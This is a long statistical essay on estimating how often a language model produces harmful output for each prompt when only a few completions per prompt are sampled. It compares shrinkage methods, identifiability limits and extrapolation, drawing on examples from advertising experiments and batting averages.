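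However, the held-out estimate for zero-count prompts depends only on n(0) and n(1), while the fitted Beta depends on every prompt. If we delete the ten prompts whose five outputs were all harmful, the Beta estimate for zero-count prompts rises from 0.0077 to 0.0099, because the between-prompt variance falls and the method shrinks more. The held-out estimate stays at 0.0110. I find this stability more sensible, since a handful of extreme prompts shouldn't determine what we believe about 900 apparently clean ones.

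Held-out regression has a clearer advantage over the fitted Beta when prompts fall into separate groups. In the earlier example, three quarters of prompts have a rate of 0.2 and one quarter have 0.8. Again with K = 5, but with unlimited prompts, the expected squared error is 0.0320 for the raw rate, 0.0217 for the fitted Beta, 0.0154 for held-out regression and 0.0145 for the best possible rule. If the harm rates follow a Beta distribution, the true posterior mean is a straight line in the count, so the regression's extra coefficients don't reduce the expected error.

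With K = 2, the advantage disappears for every population. Holding one completion out leaves only one, so m(s) has only two values, and the final estimates for counts of 0, 1 and 2 always lie on a straight line. *When is simple target encoding optimal?* (Hernández, 2026) proves a closely related result that after at most one yes/no observation, a Beta prior with the true prior's mean and variance gives exactly the same prediction as the true prior, whatever its shape.

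Hernández also compared the methods on real data by using them for target encoding. This machine learning technique replaces each value of a categorical variable, such as an advertiser's identifier, with a smoothed rate of positive outcomes for that value. Many values appear only once or twice in the training data, so the problem is much like estimating harm rates from a few completions. On 24 variables, a fitted Beta, a nonparametric prior and several other fitted methods differed by less than 0.01 nats per prediction (a nat is a unit of logarithmic loss), although on some sparse variables the difference was up to 15% of the Beta's gain. Fixing the amount of shrinkage in advance could increase the loss more. One common default adds 20 imaginary observations at the overall rate. In the 1,000-prompt example, that would give a prompt with five harmful completions out of five an estimate of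 only 0.23.

### The cost of a fixed uniform prior

The uniform prior in the last column is the flat prior introduced earlier (a = b = 1). It gives an estimate of 0.143 to each of the 900 prompts, out of 1,000, that have no harmful completions. This raises the average estimate to 0.173, more than four times the raw average of 0.042. Reporting that average would overstate how harmful the model is on these prompts.

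Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, use this prior by default to track how reliably an AI agent's reusable skills work, and they derive when it helps. For a true rate p and K outcomes, the estimate has a lower expected squared error than the raw rate if and only if

p(1 − p) ≥ K/(8K + 4)

With K = 5, shrinkage with the uniform prior has a lower expected squared error than the raw rate for harm rates between 13% and 87%. For a prompt with a harm rate of 1%, it makes the error about ten times larger, 0.0206 instead of 0.0020. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the raw rate can be the better choice near 0% and 100%. In a safety evaluation of a well-trained model, most prompts have harm rates near 0%.

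The same prior distorts the estimates less when each rate is estimated from more data. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) puts a uniform prior on the success rate of each cluster of similar prompts and assumes all prompts in a cluster share that rate. With 20 prompts in a cluster and five completions each, the prior adds only two imaginary completions to 100 real ones.

### Why plugging in the raw rate's variance fails

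Many empirical Bayes programs require a normally distributed measurement and a noise variance for each unit. Using the raw rate as the measurement, and also in place of p in the variance formula p(1 − p)/K, causes a problem for zero-count prompts. The formula gives them a noise variance of zero, so the program treats their raw rate of 0 as exact and doesn't shrink it, even though these prompts need shrinkage most.

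The prompts with some harmful completions fare badly too. In a normal model with unequal noise, each estimate is the overall average plus a fraction of the unit's distance from it, where the fraction is the between-prompt variance divided by the sum of that variance and the unit's noise variance. Applied to the example, this gives:

| Harmful out of 5 | Plug-in noise variance | Fraction kept | Estimate |
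| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 37% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 28% | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 28% | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 37% | 0.321 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 1.000 |

A prompt with four harmful completions out of five gets 0.32, and one with five gets 1. The average estimate falls to 0.023, losing almost half of the measured harm. This happens because the error in the variance depends on the error in the rate. If a prompt with a harm rate of 5% produces no harmful completions in the sample, its estimated variance is zero, but if it produces one, its estimated variance is more than three times too large.

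Oddly, ignoring the unequal noise works much better than this attempt to correct for it. The average noise variance across prompts is (0.0416 − 0.0204)/5 = 0.0042. If the evaluator uses this one value for every prompt, the normal formula keeps 81% of each prompt's distance from the average and gives exactly the estimates in the fitted Beta column.

In the Aurora paper, Ignatiadis and colleagues ran one of the main competing methods, a nonparametric search over priors, with a normal noise model and each unit's sample variance. That is a reasonable approximation for ten continuous replicates. With five harm labels per prompt, however, a prompt with no outputs labeled harmful has a sample variance of zero, so the same settings would make the method fail for reasons unrelated to how it treats the prior.

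A fairer comparison for held-out regression is a method that uses the binomial distribution directly. Koenker and Gu apply this form of the search over all priors to 320 sequences of nine thumbtack flicks, each landing point up or point down. The fitted distribution had only three rates. Like held-out regression, this method assumes nothing about the shape of the prior, and the binomial model adds no further assumption when each prompt's labels are independent and share a common rate. It also uses all K completions at once, so I expect it to do at least as well as held-out regression on harm labels in most cases. In Koenker and Gu's simulations with Poisson counts, the corresponding method clearly beat Robbins's formula.

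The search over priors also avoids two weaknesses of count-based formulas. The estimate should rise with the number of harmful completions, but Koenker and Gu point out that Robbins-type formulas don't guarantee this. If only three prompts in the example had shown four harmful completions instead of eight, m(3) would have been 0.333, below m(2) at 0.375. Averaging over held-out positions happens to restore the right order here, and Ignatiadis and colleagues suggest isotonic regression, which forces predictions to rise with the predictors. The other weakness is that when a small prompt set has no prompt with exactly one harmful completion, m(0) is zero, and every zero-count prompt again gets an estimate of zero.

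A falling m(s) is also a sign that no distribution of harm rates could produce the observed frequencies exactly. *Reasonable Uncertainty* (Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh, 2025) explains that sampling noise or a wrong binomial model can cause this. The paper notes that it happened in two of three datasets in a study of hiring discrimination, which recorded callbacks to fictitious job applications. The frequencies in the 1,000-prompt example do match a possible distribution of harm rates.

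### Graded scores and near misses

All the methods so far give every zero-count prompt the same estimate, because their labels are identical. Many judges produce more than a label. Angell and colleagues, for example, use a judge that scores each completion 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count a completion as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. A prompt with five scores of 0 and a prompt with three scores of 0.5 then both have a raw rate of zero.

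Graded scores are common elsewhere too. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses the AgentHarm benchmark, in which a judge model scores how fully an agent carried out a harmful task, from 0 to 1. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades responses on four levels of harmfulness, from negligible to high.

Aurora can use these scores as described earlier for severe completions. The regression still predicts whether the held-out completion is harmful, but now uses the sorted scores of the other completions.

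Invented numbers for the 1,000-prompt example show how much this might change. Of the 4,550 held-out completions with no harmful completion beside them, 50 are harmful. Suppose that 500 of the 4,550 have at least one near miss (a score of 0.5) beside them, and that these 500 include 30 of the 50 harmful ones. The estimated harm rate is then 30/500 = 0.060 with a near miss and 20/4,050 = 0.005 without one. A zero-count prompt with no near misses gets 0.005. A zero-count prompt with one near miss gets 0.060 in four rounds and 0.005 in the round that holds out the near miss, which averages to 0.049. With the labels alone, both prompts got 0.011.

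Sorting matters again when scores are graded, because sets of scores with the same mean may imply different chances of a harmful completion. For example, the scores (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) have the same mean. Four scores on a five-point scale can form 70 sorted patterns, so 1,000 prompts are too few to estimate a separate mean for each. A linear regression needs only five coefficients, but it can predict negative rates, which logistic regression would avoid. All the evidence for distinguishing among the zero-count prompts comes from the 50 prompts with exactly one harmful completion, so a complicated regression could easily overfit.

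The gain also depends on whether middle scores are near misses. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested a judge that used a scale from 1 to 5, with rather vague criteria for scores 1 to 4. The judge gave harmful responses an average of 4.0, lower than its scores for irrelevant responses and for repetitions of the prompt. If middle scores are uninformative, a regression with enough data will give them little weight, and the evaluator will lose only some precision. A rule that treats every middle score as a warning could do worse than using the labels alone.

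Nobody appears to have published a test of this regression on language models as of December 2026. Kher and colleagues include some results with non-binary labels but don't use held-out regression. The nearest test of what graded scores add is *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), which tests whether the shape of the upper tail of toxicity scores helps tell models apart, beyond the mean score and the average of the worst tenth. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the tail-shape parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. All four models also appeared to have heavy tails until Zhou transformed the scores to remove their upper limit of 1.

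This is a good reason to distrust fine details of score distributions in small samples, but it is little evidence about near misses. Zhou drew one completion per prompt and compared whole models, so the data can't show whether a prompt's middling completions predict its harmful ones. One could test this with data like those of Angell and colleagues, which have 10,000 scored completions per request. The test would be to draw five scores per request, fit the regression with and without the graded scores, and compare both sets of estimates with the rates from all 10,000.

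## Theory: what a few samples per prompt cannot show

More prompts would make the estimates in the 1,000-prompt example less noisy, but some uncertainty would remain even with a million. With five completions per prompt, very different collections of harm rates can produce exactly the same expected counts, and adding more prompts cannot then distinguish them. A quantity is identifiable if knowing exactly how often each count occurs would be enough to calculate it.

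### What K completions reveal

The j-th moment of the prior is the average of p to the power j across prompts. It is also the chance that j fresh completions for a randomly chosen prompt are all harmful. The first moment is the average harm rate, and the first two together give the between-prompt variance.

With K completions per prompt, the evaluator can estimate the first K moments. To estimate the third, the evaluator takes every group of three completions from the same prompt and finds the share of groups in which all three are harmful. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses this estimator and proves that it is unbiased. In the 1,000-prompt example, the five estimates are 0.0416, 0.0204, 0.0144, 0.0116 and 0.0100. There is no estimate of the sixth moment, because no prompt has six completions.

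The expected share of prompts with t harmful completions out of K is a constant times the average of p^t × (1 − p)^(K − t), where p is a prompt's rate of harmful output. Multiplied out, this contains no power of p above K, so the share depends only on the first K moments of the prior. If two priors have the same first K moments, they give the same expected share for every count, and no estimator can tell them apart from the counts. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, credit this result to a 1963 paper by Henry Teicher and note that it holds even with an unlimited sample, which here means unlimited prompts with K completions each.

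A few moments sometimes determine the whole prior. For example, two are enough if the between-prompt variance is exactly zero, because every prompt must then have the average rate. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that such cases lie on the boundary of the possible moment sequences and that more than one prior fits everywhere else. They also point out that for a fixed list of prompts, the distribution of each prompt's count formally determines that prompt's rate. But the evaluator sees only one count per prompt.

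### From one completion to two

Suppose an evaluator draws one completion per prompt (K = 1) and 5% of the completions are harmful. If 5% of the prompts always produce harmful output and the rest never do, the raw rates of 0 and 1 are exactly right, and any shrinkage makes them worse. If every prompt has a 5% harm rate, the best estimate for every prompt is 0.05. The expected data are identical in the two cases, so the evaluator can't learn from them how much to shrink.

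A second completion for each prompt separates these cases. If 5% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, both completions are harmful for 5% of prompts and the two labels never disagree. If every prompt has a 5% rate, both are harmful for only 0.25% of prompts, and the labels disagree for 9.5%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) makes the same comparison for correct and incorrect answers, to determine when a majority vote over several answers improves accuracy.

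Two moments are enough to fit a Beta distribution or to find the best straight-line shrinkage rule. They don't determine the posterior mean.

### The posterior mean needs one more moment

After s harmful completions out of K − 1, a prompt's posterior mean is

E[p^(s + 1) × (1 − p)^(K − 1 − s)] / E[p^s × (1 − p)^(K − 1 − s)]

where E is the average over the prior. The highest power of p is K, so K completions per prompt are enough to estimate it, as held-out regression does. The posterior mean given all K completions has an extra factor of p in the numerator, which brings in moment K + 1. The evaluator can only find upper and lower bounds for it.

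With K = 2 the bounds can be far apart. Suppose both completions are harmful for 1% of prompts, one is harmful for 8%, and neither is harmful for 91%. Two quite different populations produce these shares exactly. In one, a quarter of the prompts have a 20% harm rate and the rest never produce harm. In the other, 0.8% of the prompts always produce harm and the rest have a 4.2% harm rate.

| Harmful out of 2 | Posterior mean if rates are 0% and 20% | Posterior mean if rates are 4.2% and 100% | Held-out regression | Fitted Beta |
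| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.2% | 12.1% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 83% | 20% | 31% |

If both of a prompt's two completions are harmful, Liu's bounds on the third moment imply that the right estimate of its harmful rate could be anywhere from 20% to 83%. The fitted Beta's estimate of 31% comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. Held-out regression gives 20%, the lowest value consistent with the data, because each of its two predictions uses only one completion.

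More completions narrow the bounds quickly. In the 1,000-prompt example, if we treat the observed frequencies as exact, the sixth moment must lie between 0.00889 and 0.00904. This gives the following ranges:

| Harmful out of 5 | Range of possible posterior means | Held-out regression | Fitted Beta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0095 to 0.0097 | 0.0110 | 0.0077 |
| 1 | 0.129 to 0.144 | 0.136 | 0.171 |
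| 2 | 0.281 to 0.356 | 0.292 | 0.334 |
| 3 | 0.407 to 0.532 | 0.454 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.601 to 0.695 | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.889 to 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

For zero-count prompts the range is very narrow, and sampling noise matters much more. The estimate depends mainly on the number of prompts with exactly one harmful completion, which is 50 with a standard error of about 7, or 14%. So the missing moment is a minor problem for estimating posterior means at K = 5, at least in this example, but it can be the main problem with two completions per prompt.

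Economists who study hiring discrimination have the same difficulty and report bounds. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) analysed experiments that sent a few fictitious applications to each of many jobs, with names suggesting different races. They searched by computer over the distributions that match the identifiable moments to find the smallest possible share of discriminating employers. In one dataset with four applications per job, they estimate that at least half of the jobs that called back one, two or three applicants were discriminating. For jobs that called back nobody, the lower bound was only 5%.

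### Recovering the whole distribution of harm rates

An evaluator may also want the full histogram of harm rates, for instance to see how many prompts exceed 10%. Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimated histogram by the earth mover's distance. If the lists of true and estimated rates are equally long, this distance is the average gap between rates in the same position after both lists are sorted.

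The histogram of raw rates has an error of order 1/√K, however many prompts there are. Matching the estimated moments does better, with an error that Tian and colleagues bound by π/K plus a term that vanishes as N grows. They also prove that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4K) for every prior, because some pairs of priors share their first K moments but are at least 1/(2K) apart.

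The lower bound is 0.05 for K = 5 and 0.025 for K = 10. The upper bound isn't informative at these values of K. At K = 5, its π/K term is 0.63, while guessing a rate of 0.5 for every prompt can never be off by more than 0.5. The other term is also very large because it contains a factor of 3^K. Getting it below 0.1 with 95% confidence at K = 5 would take more than two billion prompts. The useful part of the theorem is how the error scales with K.

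Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove similar results for the search over all priors that Koenker and Gu recommend. They bound its error at order 1/K when K is at most a constant times log N, and at order 1/√(K log N) over a wide range of larger K. The natural log of N is 6.9 for 1,000 prompts and 13.8 for a million, so an evaluation with five or ten completions per prompt is somewhere near the boundary between the two ranges, though the theorem doesn't give the constant. In the 1/K range, doubling K halves the bound, but adding prompts doesn't lower it.

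These guarantees cover the worst possible prior, which makes them a poor guide for safety evaluations. The earth mover's distance between the true histogram and one that puts every prompt at zero equals the average harm rate. In the 1,000-prompt example that is about 0.042, so a histogram with no harmful prompts would be within the 0.05 limit. The difference between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 1% adds very little to an absolute distance, but it matters a great deal if users send a prompt thousands of times.

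Vinayak and colleagues note that many different priors can fit the same counts equally well, so a fitted histogram with three distinct harm rates isn't evidence that there are three kinds of prompts. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018) explain in *Mixtures of Experts Models* that if the prompts do fall into G groups with one rate each, the evaluator can recover the rates and group sizes only if 2G − 1 is at most K. The limit is one group with K = 2, three with K = 5, and five with K = 10.

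They illustrate this with two simulated datasets, each with 500 outcomes from two groups with true rates of 27% and 82%. With 100 units and five outcomes each, the estimates clustered around the true rates. With 250 units and two outcomes each, the estimates spread along a curve of pairs of rates that fit the data equally well. The 500 outcomes were more useful for learning the shape of the distribution when they came from fewer units.

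### Zero-count prompts

The single estimate that all zero-count prompts share when only labels are used can be right on average for the group and wrong for nearly every prompt in it. Two populations that match the frequencies of the 1,000-prompt example exactly show how different the groups can be:

| Population | Share of prompts at each harm rate | The 900 zero-count prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
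| Many prompts at zero | 83.2% at 0, 13.1% at 12.4%, 2.9% at 61%, 0.8% at 100% | About 832 never produce harm and 68 have a 12.4% rate |
| No prompt at zero | 92.7% at 0.73%, 5.7% at 36%, 1.6% at 91% | About 894 have a 0.73% rate and 6 have a 36% rate |

The average harm rate of the zero-count prompts is just under 1% in both populations. In the first, most of them are completely safe and a few dozen are fairly dangerous. In the second, nearly all of them have the same small risk. The evaluator can't tell from five labels per prompt which population the prompts come from or, if it's the first, which ones are dangerous.

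Information other than the labels can separate the prompts, as with the near misses discussed earlier. In a model that Kline and Walters fitted to data from another hiring experiment, an employer that called back only the two applicants with white-sounding names had a 62% chance of being a discriminator. The chance rose to 80% if those two also had the weaker applications. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter review models that let a unit's chance of belonging to each group depend on such information. They note that little is known about when such models are identifiable, so adding this information doesn't automatically remove the problem.

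### Extrapolating to many tries

The shape of the prior matters much more when the evaluator wants to know what happens over many tries. Suppose a set of prompts has an average harm rate of 0.011, the held-out estimate for zero-count prompts in the example. If every prompt has that rate, 67% of prompts will give at least one harmful completion in 100 tries. If 5.5% of the prompts have a 20% rate and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is still 0.011, but only about 5.5% of prompts will give a harmful completion in 100 tries.

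These two cases share only their average, and five completions per prompt are enough to tell them apart easily. Among 1,000 prompts, about one would show two or more harmful completions in the first case and about 14 in the second. The two populations in the table above match on all five moments, so their expected counts at K = 5 are identical. Yet with 100 completions per prompt, 17% of prompts would give at least one harmful completion if many prompts have a rate of zero, and 55% would if none do. These are the lowest and highest values possible under any prior that fits the frequencies. The fitted Beta predicts 21%, and five completions per prompt can't show whether that is close.

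The trouble comes mostly from prompts with harm rates between about 1/100 and 1/5. A prompt with a 1% rate has a 5% chance of producing a harmful output in five completions and a 63% chance in 100. Singh and Singh treat rates in this range as a warning sign, but show that the amount of risk in this range doesn't determine how wide the bounds are. In one test with 16 samples per problem, they changed only the easy problems, and the relative width of the bounds varied by a factor of 28.

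They also measured the ambiguity on real data, using a public dataset with 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 mathematics or programming problems. The quantity of interest was pass@k, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts. It has the same form as the chance of at least one harmful completion. They worked out what an evaluation with unlimited problems but only K attempts at each could reveal about 1,000 attempts:

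| Model and problems | pass@1000 from the full data | Possible values with K = 16 | Possible values with K = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics (MATH) | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming (CodeContests) | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

The programming problems are the better analogy for a safety evaluation of a well-trained model, because 87 of the 140 had no correct solution in 10,000 attempts. Sixteen samples left the answer uncertain by a factor of about two, and 64 samples almost removed the uncertainty. These ranges assume unlimited prompts, so those from a real evaluation would be wider.

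Singh and Singh give a simple interval that also accounts for the limited number of prompts. The evaluator first computes a 95% confidence interval, from a to b, for the share of prompts that produce no harm in K completions. The share that would produce no harm in k completions is then between a^(k/K) and b, with at least the same confidence. The lower end corresponds to all prompts having the same harm rate, and the upper end to no further prompts producing harm. In the 1,000-prompt example, a is 0.880 and b is 0.918, so between 8% and 92% of prompts would produce harm within 100 completions. The interval is valid for any prior, but it is too wide to be of much use, partly because it ignores how often each prompt produced harm and uses only whether it did.

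A forecast much more precise than these bounds must get its precision from an assumption about the prior. For example, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Beta-binomial extrapolation, which fills in the missing moments by assuming that the prior is a Beta distribution. Pahan Dewasurendra made the same point in the title of a 2026 paper, *Extrapolation is an assumption*. Milletarì and Kundu describe that paper as a study of confidence intervals and identification limits for pass@k.

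The direct remedy is to sample some prompts many more times. In the example, the evaluator could choose 50 of the 900 zero-count prompts at random and draw 100 new completions for each. About four of the 50 should show any harm if most zero-count prompts have a harm rate of zero, and about 26 should if nearly all of them have a rate of 0.73%. This takes 5,000 completions, as many as the original evaluation. Using those completions to test another 1,000 prompts five times each would leave the two populations just as hard to tell apart.

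## Simulations and field data with unequal noise

An evaluator who draws 100 completions for some prompts and five for the others gets raw rates of very unequal precision. Statisticians have compared shrinkage methods on similarly uneven data from baseball, online advertising and research on neighbourhoods. Some of these comparisons test Aurora against stronger methods than the James-Stein formula. They also show that a unit's number of observations may be related to the rate the analyst wants to estimate, a problem that can't arise when every unit has the same number.

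### Four methods for unequal noise

Suppose unit i has one measurement with a known noise variance V_i. The textbook formula, applied to harm labels earlier, uses a normal prior with mean m and variance A for the true values. It moves the measurement a fraction V_i/(V_i + A) of the way to m.

Analysts often choose m and A by maximum likelihood, which works best if the normal prior is right. Xie, Kou and Brown (2012), in *SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model*, keep the formula but choose the m and A that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), an unbiased estimate of the total squared error. This makes the result less sensitive to a wrong prior. A more flexible version chooses the fractions from the data, requiring only that noisier measurements move at least as large a fraction of the way towards m. According to Xie and colleagues, the optimality of these estimators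 doesn't depend heavily on the noise being normal.

Nonparametric maximum likelihood, as described earlier, searches over all priors. In practice, the analyst lays a fine grid over the possible true values and finds the weights on the grid points that make the data most likely. Kiefer and Wolfowitz developed the theory in 1956, but Koenker and Gu explain that computation remained slow until modern convex optimisation. The method has no smoothing parameter to tune. Usually only a few grid points get any weight, and for priors with thin tails their number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of units.

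Both methods assume that a unit's noise variance is unrelated to its true value. *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean* (Weinstein, Ma and colleagues, 2015) avoids this assumption by sorting units into bins with similar noise variances. Within each bin, a James-Stein-type formula shrinks the measurements towards the bin's average. The default number of bins is the cube root of the number of units, so 500 units give seven bins. If the noise is normal with known variances, the method's expected total error is never larger than that of the raw measurements.

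Jiafeng Chen's method, called CLOSE, lets the prior change smoothly with the standard error instead of using bins. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, describes three steps:

1. Regress the measurements on their standard errors to estimate the average true value at each level of precision. Estimate the spread of the true values in a similar way, by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measurements.
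2. Subtract that average from each measurement, divide by that spread, and run nonparametric maximum likelihood on the results.
3. Compute the posterior means and convert them back to the original scale.

The method assumes that the prior has the same shape at every level of precision and that only its centre and width change.

A simulation by Weinstein and colleagues shows when it helps to allow for a link between noise and true values. The noise variances were spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, so the raw measurements had an average squared error of 0.55. When the true values were unrelated to the noise, SURE and the group-linear method both approached an error of 0.336 as the number of units grew, but SURE did better with a moderate number of units. When each unit's true value equalled its noise variance, SURE's error could not fall below 0.054, while the group-linear error approached zero.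 However, with a more skewed distribution of variances, the group-linear method did no better than SURE even at 500 units.

### Aurora in simulations

Ignatiadis and colleagues tested Aurora, which predicts each replicate from the unit's other replicates in sorted order, on 10,000 simulated units with ten replicates each. In the homoskedastic cases, every replicate had a noise variance of 4, so the plain mean of ten had an error of 0.40. The true means followed a normal distribution or took three equally spaced values. The noise was normal, uniform or Laplace (which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal). They gave James-Stein the true noise variance but gave nonparametric maximum likelihood only each unit's sample variance.

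With normally distributed true means, Auroral (the linear version) came close to the best method for every noise shape. When the noise was normal too, it tied with James-Stein, so estimating ten coefficients added negligible error with 10,000 units. In a larger run with widely spread true means, the fitted weights were nearly equal for normal noise and concentrated around the median for Laplace noise. For uniform noise, the smallest and largest of the ten replicates each got a weight of about one half, which matters a lot because the midpoint between them has an error of only 0.18.

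When the true mean could take only three values, the nearest-neighbour version of Aurora did best for all three noise shapes. Unlike a linear rule, nonparametric maximum likelihood can also pull estimates towards three separate values, and it did almost as well as Aurora when the noise was normal.

In the three heteroskedastic settings, the noise variance differed from unit to unit. Ignatiadis and colleagues gave the true variances to SURE and one version of the group-linear method. A second version used sample variances.

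| True means | Noise | Best method | Aurora's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, unrelated to the variance | Normal | SURE and group-linear, both with true variances | Level with regression on the plain mean |
| Equal to the variance of the unit's average | Normal | Group-linear with true variances, by a wide margin | Better than group-linear with sample variances |
| Equal to the variance of the unit's average | Uniform | Group-linear with true variances, by a wide margin | Better than group-linear with sample variances |

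The wide margin is little guide to practice, because in those two settings the true mean equals the variance, so a method that knows the variance could in principle predict the mean perfectly. The comparison with sample variances is more realistic, and Aurora did best in it. Auroral also beat Coey and Cunningham's regression on the plain mean in the second setting, even though the noise was normal. The spread of a unit's ten replicates carries some information about its variance, and therefore about its true mean, which is lost when the replicates are averaged.

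The last simulation used Pareto noise, which is skewed and produces occasional very large values. Auroral had the lowest error in every setting, with 20 or 100 replicates and 10,000 or 100,000 units. It even beat a maximum likelihood estimator that was designed for the Pareto distribution but doesn't share information between units.

Sorting offers no such gain for harm labels, because the number of harmful completions already contains all the information the labels give about the rate. The simulations also used at least ten replicates per unit and many more than 500 units, while a typical evaluation has five completions for each of 500 prompts.

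### The Google advertising test

The field test by Ignatiadis and colleagues had only four replicates per unit. The data came from a one-week experiment at Google, which wanted to know how a change affected each advertiser's cost per click. Google splits its users at random into groups called streaming buckets, and each replicate was the difference in an advertiser's cost per click between treated and untreated users in one bucket. The test covered the more than 50,000 advertisers with the most clicks.

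The baseline was the aggregate estimate, which pools all four buckets before computing the difference. The truth was the same kind of estimate from six other weeks of the experiment, three before the test week and three after it. They repeated the analysis for the click-through rate, the share of displayed ads that users click. The table gives the change in mean squared error relative to the baseline, with standard errors:

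| Method | Cost per click | Click-through rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean of the four buckets | −8.1% (±9.8) | −1.0% (±1.2) |
| Regression on the mean of the other buckets | −48.1% (±6.0) | −33.7% (±0.9) |
| Regression on the aggregate of the other buckets | −49.7% (±5.8) | −34.0% (±0.9) |
| Auroral | −63.7% (±4.2) | −37.1% (±0.9) |

The true improvement is probably larger, because the six-week estimate is itself noisy, and that noise adds the same amount to every method's measured error. If all seven weeks were equally informative and the effects didn't change, removing that noise would raise the reductions to about 74% and 43%.

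Most of the gain comes from shrinkage itself. A regression on a single summary already cuts the measured error by about half for cost per click and by a third for click-through rate. Sorting the replicates adds 14 percentage points to that reduction for cost per click but only three for click-through rate. Click-through rate is the closer analogue of a harm rate, since each displayed ad either gets a click or doesn't. But each bucket's rate averages many ad views, so it carries much more information than one harm label. The test also left out SURE, the group-linear method and nonparametric maximum likelihood, so it can't show whether Auroral would have beaten them.

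### Batting averages

Baseball data resemble harm labels more closely. Each at-bat (a turn at hitting) either produces a hit or doesn't, and some players have far more at-bats than others. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) used the first three months of the 2005 Major League season to predict each player's average for the rest of it. The data covered 567 players with at least 11 at-bats in those three months, and Brown checked the predictions for the 499 who also had at least 11 in the rest of the season.

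Brown first transformed each batting average by taking the arcsine of the square root of (hits + 1/4)/(K + 1/2), where K is the number of at-bats. On this scale, the noise variance is close to 1/(4K) whatever the player's true rate, so methods for normal noise with known variances can handle binomial data. One of Brown's simulations used a between-player variance of 0.0011. With that value, the textbook formula keeps 41% of a player's distance from the mean after 158 at-bats, but only 10% after 25.

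The table gives each method's squared error as a fraction of the raw average's, after subtracting the noise in the second-half results. The first five rows come from Brown, and the others from Weinstein and colleagues, who used the same data.

| Method | All players | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same prediction for everyone in the column | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
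| Normal prior, maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Normal prior, method of moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| James-Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Binomial mixture | 0.588 | 0.314 | 0.156 |
| SURE, flexible version | 0.408 | 0.261 | 0.091 |
| Nonparametric maximum likelihood | 0.306 | 0.326 | 0.173 |
| The same, using at-bats as a predictor | 0.301 | 0.261 | 0.141 |
| Group-linear | 0.302 | 0.325 | 0.178 |

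The raw average did worst in every column, worse even than predicting the mean for every player. Brown estimated that raw averages would need about 3.6 months of data to predict as well as the overall mean. They would need about one and a half seasons among non-pitchers and more than three among pitchers, because the players within each group are more alike. Similarly, the more alike a set of prompts is, the more completions an evaluator may need before a prompt's raw harm rate predicts better than the average.

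The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. In Brown's simulations, the gaps between methods for non-pitchers had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.20, so another season could easily change the order. Weinstein and colleagues reshuffled each player's hits at random across the season, which guarantees that the player's rate is constant over the season. For non-pitchers, the reshuffling lowered the group-linear error to 0.175 and the SURE error to 0.219, reversing their order.

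Real players' rates may not be quite constant. Brown found little evidence of change between half-seasons, but over ten-day periods, 32 of 419 players varied more than is plausible with a constant rate.

### When the number of trials is related to ability

The two versions of the normal prior use the same shrinkage formula and differ only in how they estimate the prior's mean and variance, yet their errors for all players are 0.593 and 0.902. Brown attributes this gap largely to a link between at-bats and ability. Managers let good hitters bat more often, and pitchers, who are mostly poor hitters, bat rarely. In the first half, non-pitchers averaged .255 with about 158 at-bats each, and pitchers averaged .153 with about 25.

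Maximum likelihood gives more weight to players with many at-bats, because their averages are more precise. Those players are mostly good hitters with similar abilities, so the method underestimates how much ability varies across the league. It then shrinks nearly everyone to almost the same value, which is too high for the pitchers. The method of moments weights players more equally when it estimates the variance, and shrinks less. Among pitchers alone, at-bats and averages were almost uncorrelated, and maximum likelihood did slightly better than the method of moments.

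The results also depend on the error measure. When Brown weighted each player's squared error by first-half at-bats, the maximum likelihood version improved to 0.607 and the method of moments scored 0.626. Precision weighting does little harm if the analyst mainly cares about the units with the most data, but it does more harm if a safety evaluator wants a good estimate for every prompt.

*Asymptotically optimal nonparametric empirical Bayes via predictive recursion* (2012) and the binomial mixture in the table both use the correct noise model, treating hits as binomial counts with no transformation. The mixture still did worse than James-Stein for all players together, though it did better within each group. The group-linear method did well for all players together because it estimates a separate average for players with few at-bats. Nonparametric maximum likelihood did about as well without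 using at-bats as a predictor, probably because a flexible prior can have one cluster for pitchers and another for everyone else.

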